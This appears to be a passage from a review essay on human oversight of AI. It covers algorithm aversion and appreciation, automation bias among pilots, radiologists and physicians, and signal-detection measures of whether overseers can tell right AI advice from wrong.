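People gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm in all three tasks, even when the question was about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict its result. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but participants had given it about 0.11 less.

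Participants may have had this preference without being prejudiced in favour of machines. In the attraction task, the human label mentioned 48 people and the other mentioned only "an algorithm", so participants could reasonably have guessed that the algorithm drew on more data than 48 people's opinions. But the gap was just as large in the photograph task, where the labels were more alike because both mentioned the estimates of participants in an earlier study.

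A further experiment, with 671 people, made the difference in quality explicit. Some participants saw advice from one person, chosen at random from 314, and others saw advice from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The right weight would have been about 0.5 for one stranger and nearly 1 for an average of 314 people, so the shortfall was about 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. Participants showed algorithm appreciation, in that they relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but they also underused the algorithm more.

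#### When the rival is oneself

Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, without the practice round. They told 403 people about a model built by transportation analysts and asked which estimate should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the model's estimate and another participant's, 88 per cent chose the model's, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own estimate.

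Participants' confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, at about 3.8 out of 5. They rated their own estimates at 2.9 and another participant's at 2.5. The 22-point drop seems to come from how people saw themselves, though a researcher who had tested only the choice between self and model might have attributed it to distrust of the model. Two-thirds of people still preferred the model to themselves, but they had not yet seen the information about the state they would be ranking, whereas an overseer who has just interviewed a client already has an opinion to defend.

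#### National security professionals

The last of the main experiments compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly as government employees or contractors. Everyone made the photograph estimate and three forecasts, such as the probability that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

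This looks like a general reluctance to take advice rather than algorithm aversion. Yaniv also found this reluctance among his more knowledgeable students. The accuracy result is less secure because it depends on only three events. For one of them, the advice gave a 12 per cent probability to something that happened, so ignoring the advice was no mistake.

### How the two sets of results fit together

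| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues (label experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Chose whose forecasts would set their pay | Revised an estimate after seeing advice |
| Human in the comparison | Themselves, or in one study a stranger | Other people |
| Knowledge of past accuracy | Some saw results, others did not | None |
| Quality of the machine | Better than the human | Same advice under both labels |
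| Main finding | Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it | People gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's |

The findings of Logg and colleagues and those of the 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion* can both be true. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no results chose the model at least as often as the human, much as their own participants did. They complain that other researchers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, when its experiments tested how people choose after seeing an algorithm err.

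Mistakes don't always have this effect, either. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra from the late 1990s in which participants agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a person, and still did after seeing the system err.

On her first day, an overseer has seen no mistakes and may trust the algorithm more than she would trust a stranger. After a few months she has seen some, and her trust may fall further than it would have for a colleague with the same record. Surveys of overseers in the same office in the first week and the sixth month could therefore produce opposite results.

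### Averages over many studies

Several teams have pooled the results of such experiments in meta-analyses, which express every result on a common scale. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In the photograph task, the average weights were 0.45 and 0.30, a difference of 0.15, and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was about 0.42. Here a positive d means that people favoured the machine, and a negative d means that they favoured the human.

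Suppose one group rates an AI adviser, another rates a human adviser, and both sets of ratings form bell curves of equal width. If d is 0, someone picked at random from the group rating the AI has an even chance of giving a higher rating than someone picked at random from the other group. The chance is 44 per cent when d is −0.21, 36 per cent when it is −0.50, and 58 per cent when it is 0.27. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of −0.21 means the AI's average rating is about a third of a point lower.

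Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of research on how consumers respond to AI. On average, participants mildly preferred humans (d = −0.21). Responses became less negative over time, especially when researchers asked about competence or performance, and aversion came close to zero in the most recent years. The effects also shrank as the studies became more realistic. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, similarly found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI in 287 effect sizes from 136 studies. The two teams probably drew on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

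#### Capability and personal treatment

An average near zero could combine strong preferences for and against AI. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which people would prefer, using 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people favoured AI (d = 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they favoured humans (d = −0.50, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

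In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a news story about the research, co-author Jackson Lu says that people want others to see them as unique and doubt that AI can grasp their personal situation. People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations. These figures exclude eight outliers. The last column gives the range in which the results of about 80 per cent of similar new studies should fall.

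| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Average d | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Capability alone was not enough to make people prefer AI. But the averages predict the results of single studies poorly. Even in the combination most favourable to AI, a new experiment could easily find a slight preference for humans, and in two of the other three it could find a slight preference for AI. Tasks also differ in many ways at once, so the two conditions may be proxies for some other difference. Qin and colleagues replaced one or both conditions with ratings of how much logic or emotion a task involves, but none of those combinations significantly predicted where people would prefer AI.

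People also favoured AI more when each participant saw only one source, as in the label experiments, than when each participant judged both. They favoured it more in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. An organisation may therefore find that its staff favour AI more in surveys than in their work.

The meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to physical robots than to software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. The disagreement matters little for an overseer who works with risk scores on a screen, but it shows how much a meta-analysis's average depends on which experiments it includes.

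The age of the studies is a larger problem. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' list date from 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. If aversion has been fading, as Zehnle and colleagues report, −0.50 may overstate people's current aversion on the same tasks.

### From consumers to overseers

Most of these experiments did not involve overseers. Qin and colleagues' list includes studies of restaurant customers, hotel guests, newspaper readers, investors, patients and job applicants. A few are about people who work with automated aids, and one is about whether teachers take advice from computer models.

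A patient who prefers a human doctor is choosing who will treat her, whereas a doctor who oversees an AI is weighing its diagnosis against her own. The gap between 88 and 66 per cent in the airline task shows how much the answer can change when the alternative is one's own judgement. The patient's wish for personal treatment may only partly carry over to the doctor, who doesn't need the AI to see her as unique but may still think her patient is an unusual case.

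A preference, such as a diner's for a human waiter, is also not an error, and d only measures how strongly people hold it. To judge an overseer, one needs to know how often the AI was right and how often the overseer was. If a hospital's doctors rated AI half a standard deviation below a colleague, they might be prejudiced, or the hospital might have bought a poor system.

Overseers and consumers also differ in experience. In many consumer studies, people imagine a service and react to it once, whereas an overseer may handle hundreds of cases with the same system. She learns something about its mistakes, though sometimes only months later. The national security professionals resemble her more than hotel guests do, but there were only 70 of them, and they too had no record of the algorithm's performance.

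The consumer research still gives some indication of what overseers believe before they start the job, since they come from the same public. It suggests that they will initially doubt an AI that assesses job interviews more than one that flags suspicious payments. The research is more directly useful for understanding people affected by AI decisions, because they are in much the same position as the participants.

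### Whether a human overseer reassures outsiders

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatment. One hospital follows DocBot's plans automatically. In the other, doctors review each plan and may change it. The article also reviews the research and reports that a growing number of studies find people more comfortable when a human takes part in the decision. This holds both for people affected by AI decisions and for members of the public asked to imagine them.

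Patients who want a doctor involved may expect her to catch mistakes, notice what is unusual about them and show some empathy. They may also think they could ask her for an explanation, persuade her to change her mind or hold her responsible if the treatment fails. Even a human whose role is purely symbolic can make the process feel familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

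The doctor's presence alone does not ensure that she catches mistakes. In a hypothetical example from In-Mind, DocBot diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly and doctors 80 per cent. If there are two possible diagnoses and the mistakes are independent, DocBot and the doctor will disagree in about 26 cases out of 100. DocBot will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
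|---|---|
| Always accepts DocBot's diagnosis | 90 |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 85 |
| Always overrides | 80 |
| Overrides only when DocBot is wrong | 98 |

The patients in the second hospital would be right to trust it more only if more than half of the doctor's overrides were correct. In-Mind concludes that it is still uncertain how effective human oversight is. People working with a more accurate AI may do slightly better than people alone, but their involvement tends to make the AI's decisions less accurate. Consistent with this, the radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI's help became no more accurate on average.

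Patients may also value things that an accuracy figure doesn't measure. A doctor who understands the case can listen to an objection and change the plan, so a patient who wants to be able to appeal has a good reason to prefer the doctor's hospital. That trust is misplaced if the doctor understands DocBot's output no better than the patient does or, like some of the Polish advisers, is not really free to override it.

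## Accepting wrong advice from a machine

A doctor who reviews an AI's treatment plans protects patients only if she notices the bad ones. Automation bias involves two errors: following wrong machine advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission).

In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots dealing with an engine fire to shut down the healthy engine. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). Pilots can also err when the machine gives no warning. For example, an aircraft on autopilot might slowly lose height without setting off an alarm, and the pilot might not compare the altimeter with the flight plan.

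In both cases, something in the cockpit contradicted the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues treat such a contradiction as part of the definition of automation bias, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing available contradicts it has made a mistake but hasn't shown the bias.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

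Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. They had to press a particular button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the map and gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

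| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka doesn't report the 6.0 directly. It is what remains of the total after subtracting the other two rows.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of this group followed all six. They could have caught every wrong instruction by looking at the map or the gauges.

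The trade article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) said the gap in performance should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the aid still got five more events right overall. Each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses, and each failure of the aid removed about 0.52. If students had treated a less reliable aid the same way, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about a fifth of events. The aid also looks less useful if the events it gets wrong are the dangerous ones.

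The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that 82 per cent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 per cent. A questionnaire would have shown that they trusted it too little, yet they followed it when the gauges plainly contradicted it.

### Complacency, appreciation and reasonable bets

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey define complacency as detecting fewer malfunctions in an automated system than one would under manual control. It overlaps considerably with errors of omission, because both can come from not looking. Someone can also show automation bias while paying close attention, by studying the evidence against a recommendation and still following it.

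People can show automation bias without algorithm appreciation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. The reverse also occurs. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants preferred advice labelled as an algorithm's but still gave it far too little weight when it pooled 314 people's estimates.

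Automation bias is harder to distinguish from reasonable reliance on a system. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes ten minutes, an overseer may be right to accept its routine recommendations unchecked, even though some will be wrong. Her mistakes alone don't show that her policy was bad. The students in the simulator had less reason to skip checking, because a correct instrument was on the same screen, though looking at it did take attention away from the joystick task.

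People also make errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine failed to flag. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling people's errors with alerting systems "over-reliance", because the word suggests a single cause and leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which don't address every cause. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them. A reader might spend more time on the areas the software marked and less on the rest of the image without deciding to trust the software.

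The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in that test. In ordinary screening, AI can cause some misses and still help overall. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0.

### Radiologists and a run of good advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

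| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare scores with good advice to scores with bad advice, so the gap includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. For example, if an inexperienced reader would have got 60 per cent right on her own, good advice raised her score by 20 points and bad advice lowered it by 40.

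#### Was it reasonable to defer?

By the eleventh mammogram, a reader had some reason to trust the system. Suppose that she recognised all ten suggestions as correct, and that beforehand she had thought every level of accuracy equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that the next suggestion is right at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent. If she is right 80 per cent of the time herself and their errors are independent, the formula for disagreements gives the system a 73 per cent chance of being right when the two differ. Even a reader who is right 90 per cent of the time should lean slightly towards the system, at 55 per cent. (BI-RADS has more than two categories, so both could be wrong, but the odds between them stay the same.)

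The good start misled her, because the system was right on only 70 per cent of the remaining cases. If she had known that, she should have kept her own view in most disagreements. The change would also have been hard for her to notice, because with two possible answers she would expect to disagree with a 92 per cent accurate system in about 10 cases out of 40, and with a 70 per cent accurate one in about 15. Unless someone told her the right answers, she could easily have blamed the extra disagreements on difficult images.

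This defence relies on averages, though, and the reader could see the particular mammogram. When the image is clear, her own judgement deserves more weight than it does on average, so deferring to the machine is much harder to excuse than when the image is doubtful. The percentages don't separate clear images from doubtful ones.

They also do not show how often radiologists make mistakes at work. Sánchez points out that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. In that study, clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases.

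#### Does experience protect?

Experience only partly protected people from wrong AI advice in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but it seemed to protect them almost completely in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). In the second study, 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. Residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation did so in 90.7 and 89.3 per cent of cases.

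The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read the findings in words, so an experienced person could probably see that something was wrong. The advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 to 1 when it was wrong. But the study had only ten people in each group, too few to establish that experience removes the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an older flight study found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Long experience with a reliable autopilot may teach pilots that they seldom need to check it.

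### Trained doctors and a flawed chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians were given the recommendations unaltered, while the other half were given a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

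Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician belonged to. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their leading diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
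| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The researchers assigned physicians at random, so the inserted errors very probably caused the difference. The effect on the flawed cases was larger than the averages show. If the groups did equally well on the other three cases, the 14-point difference came from a gap of about 28 points on the flawed ones. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only those people, they lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

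No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 73 per cent, the flawed advice did no harm overall, and the whole gap between the groups came from good advice helping the other group. If they would have scored 85 per cent, the good advice added nothing, and the whole gap came from the errors.

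Other trials don't settle which is closer to the truth. Sánchez reports one in which 50 physicians worked through six cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent against 74 per cent for those without it. So small a benefit would suggest that the errors did most of the damage. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI may help physicians more when they have had training in it, as everyone in Qazi and colleagues' trial had. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard on 72 trained physicians.)

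### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when the overseer doesn't consult contrary evidence within her reach, and strong when she knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Evidence counts as within reach if someone with the expertise her role requires could, with reasonable effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine.

Their example of weak bias is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with electronic decision support. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect support increased errors of omission by about a third and errors of commission by about two-thirds, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have revealed the mistake.

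Jovchevski and colleagues cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025) for strong automation bias. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, or 7 per cent of assisted estimates. But the experts may have reasoned the same way in all 67 cases, and it seems odd to call them biased only when the result was bad. A split of 29 to 38 could also easily arise by chance if switching neither helped nor harmed on average.

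#### The loan officer

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer to an AI after looking at a case can be biased even if they lack confidence in their own judgement, when a sceptic might say that deferring is rational. In their example, a loan officer assesses an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income. He thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and the AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with such incomes, yet he defers because it has generally been accurate. They argue that if the decision proves wrong, he was biased.

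Suppose the AI is right about 90 per cent of applicants overall but only 60 per cent of those with irregular incomes, while the officer is right about 70 per cent of that second group. If he went by the AI's overall record, he would give it a 79 per cent chance of being right when they disagreed. If he went by its record on similar applicants, he would give it a 39 per cent chance and keep his own view. He relied on the overall record, which was a mistake whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

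If the officer is right about only half of such applicants, however, the AI's chance of being right rises to 60 per cent, and he should defer despite its known weakness. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that self-confidence plays no part in deciding whether trust is well calibrated. They are right about the feeling itself, but the officer's actual accuracy matters, and his confidence may be his only evidence of it. The example shows that strong automation bias can exist, and that to identify it an observer needs the accuracy records of both the officer and the AI for the relevant kind of case.

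#### Who is to blame

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias in high-stakes work as negligence, because the overseer could have checked the advice, her role required it, and she exposed someone else to an avoidable risk. This charge depends on whether she could feasibly have checked. When an employer leaves staff no time to verify anything, they cannot in practice find the contrary evidence, and whoever set the workload is to blame instead.

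An overseer with strong automation bias isn't careless, because she does look before accepting the machine's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that she gives up a judgement that was hers to make, which compromises her autonomy and her duty to exercise human judgement. They accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they can't verify. The argument is strongest when she has a specific reason to think the machine is wrong about the person it is assessing. Without such a reason, insisting on her own judgement could harm the people she is supposed to protect.

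Some people defer to a machine to protect themselves, rather than because of either kind of bias. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

### Which causes have support

Good evidence supports the explanation that people accept a machine's wrong advice because checking it takes effort. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. The students read how reliable each source was, so checking took no effort. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make errors with automation mainly because they fail to check, although the students in this study did not have to fly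 an aircraft at the same time.

The more accurate a system has been, the less often checking it turns up a mistake. An overseer who checks everything finds about one mistake per 17 recommendations if the system errs 6 per cent of the time, and one per 100 if it errs 1 per cent of the time. In the simulator, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, but this is only a correlation. Dratsch and colleagues gave every reader accurate advice at first, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of past accuracy either.

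A heavy workload probably increases automation bias, but people also show the bias without one. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it even when people had only one task. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Feeling responsible may also affect whether people accept wrong advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so asking overseers whether they checked may not reveal whether they did.

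Seeing the results of their decisions should help people discover a machine's mistakes, but the machine's advice can also shape those results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. At those rates, about 65 per cent of the first group would recover and 48 per cent of the second, which makes the labels look right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates only among patients who were given the drug. Most evidently didn't, and on average physicians rated the drug's effectiveness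 at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

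## Measuring whether an overseer can tell good advice from bad

Experiments on automation bias count how often people follow wrong advice. An overseer could bring that count to zero by rejecting everything the machine recommends, so a low count doesn't show that she can tell good advice from bad. To test that, researchers have to compare how often she follows the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

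### Why the rate of agreement is not enough

Suppose two overseers, both employment advisers, each disagree with an algorithm about 100 clients on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the client needs extra support. In each set of cases, the algorithm is right 60 times and the overseer 40 times. Overseer A accepts 30 of the 60 right recommendations and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Overseer B accepts 45 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

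Overseers A and B each accept the algorithm's advice in 50 cases out of 100, but A ends up with 50 correct decisions and B with 80. A accepts half the right advice and half the wrong advice, and could have done as well by tossing a coin. A manager who looked only at how often they override the algorithm would think them equally sceptical.

An agreement rate is even harder to interpret when it includes cases where the adviser and the algorithm never disagreed. If the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the adviser will agree with the algorithm 62 per cent of the time without ever opening its report. Ibrahim and colleagues object to agreement as a measure of reliance for this reason. Some researchers instead count how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, which leaves out agreement by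 coincidence. But this measure, the switch fraction, is the same for A and B.

### Two rates instead of one

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where the person and the AI start out with different answers:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switches to the AI's answer.
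- Relative self-reliance covers cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she keeps her own answer.

B's relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 35/40, or 0.875. A scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect overseer would score 1.

An older method counts people as over-relying whenever they finish with the same wrong answer as the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that this includes people who had already given that answer on their own. Someone who makes many mistakes could therefore look over-reliant without having taken any advice. Of the 22 studies in their review, ten used the older method, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two used a scheme that sorts the AI's influence into helpful and harmful.

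The review found 13 studies that measured over-reliance but only 8 that measured under-reliance. Few of the reviewed studies tested experts, and 7 used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Most treated reliance as fixed, although it may change as an overseer gets to know a system.

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates are needed to measure whether an overseer can tell good advice from bad. Suppose overseer C accepts 45 of the 60 right recommendations and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Her relative AI reliance is 0.75, the same as B's, but she makes only 55 correct decisions out of 100 because she accepts three-quarters of the recommendations whether they are right or wrong.

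### Separating skill from leaning

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory converts the two rates into a measure of skill and a measure of bias. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who receive advice from AI.

Suppose that each time the AI contradicts an overseer, she judges how plausible its answer is. Right answers seem more plausible to her on average, but some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. She accepts an answer if its plausibility passes her threshold.

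Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between her average impression of right answers and her average impression of wrong ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far her threshold lies above or below the midpoint between those averages. (It has nothing to do with the weight c in the model of radiologists and fact-checkers.) Let H be the share of right advice that she accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. If her impressions form two bell curves of equal width, then

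d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. H is the same as relative AI reliance, and F is 1 minus relative self-reliance. For B, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.125) is −1.15, which makes d′ about 1.8 and c about 0.24.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 30 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
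| Correct decisions | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.24 | −0.67 |

A positive criterion means the overseer leans towards her own answer, and a negative one means she leans towards the AI's. The criterion can reveal her default trust, which she has before examining the case, because it affects how she treats right and wrong advice alike. Sensitivity can't, because it comes from examining the case. C's criterion is what one would expect from someone who presumes the machine knows better.

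Like a record of overrides, however, the criterion doesn't show whether a leaning comes from distrust of machines or from overconfidence.

### Where the threshold should be

A neutral criterion is best only if the AI is right in half of the disagreements and both errors are equally bad. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule for people who check AI-written work. For accepting or rejecting advice, it becomes

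best c = (1/d′) × ln [(W × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (R × cost of rejecting right advice)],

where R and W are the shares of disagreements in which the AI is right and wrong. The next table applies the rule to someone with B's sensitivity, with equal costs.

| AI right, out of 100 disagreements | Best criterion | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with B's criterion of 0.24 |
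|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 67% | 8% | 84 | 84 |
| 60 | −0.22 | 87% | 25% | 83 | 80 |
| 90 | −1.20 | 98% | 61% | 92 | 76 |

If the AI is right in 90 disagreements out of 100, this overseer makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold at which she accepts 61 per cent of the wrong advice. She would score very badly in an experiment that counted only how often she followed wrong advice. Keeping B's threshold would give her a good score, but she would make 16 more mistakes.

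When the AI is right 60 times out of 100, B makes two or three fewer correct decisions than she could because she leans slightly towards her own judgement. But if accepting wrong advice did about 2.3 times as much damage as rejecting right advice, her threshold would be right. A manager therefore can't call a threshold too high or too low without knowing how good the AI is and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

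Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, warn that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. They address this by putting true but surprising statements next to the errors and scoring whether people leave the true statements alone.

They also raise the practical difficulty that a checking task contains few errors. If an overseer accepts none of the wrong advice she sees, F is 0 and d′ becomes infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, so that 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 6. This allows d′ to be calculated but adds no evidence. An overseer who rejects 7 of 8 wrong recommendations has the same relative self-reliance as B, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. An office might need months of cases to tell her from someone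 who guesses.

Pooling all kinds of recommendations can also mislead. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies signal detection to the case itself, with the machine's output as one piece of evidence. The best policy then uses two thresholds for deciding that there is a problem, a lower one when the system has raised an alarm and a higher one when it has not. A doctor who diagnoses cancer more readily in scans the AI has flagged may therefore be using the AI correctly.

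### What the measures show in practice

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets covering 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, about 150 of whom were dermatologists or endoscopists. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If these averages belonged to one person, her d′ would be about 0.4 and her criterion about 0.6, meaning little ability to tell good advice from bad and a clear bias towards her own answers.

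The AI was right in roughly 62 of every 100 disagreements. People decided about 52 of them correctly, and would have got 62 right by always giving way. Someone who looked only at the 80 per cent might have praised their vigilance, but most of it came from a habit of keeping their first answer. (In four of the ten sets, the same people had not answered with and without advice, so the team inferred the switching by comparing separate groups.)

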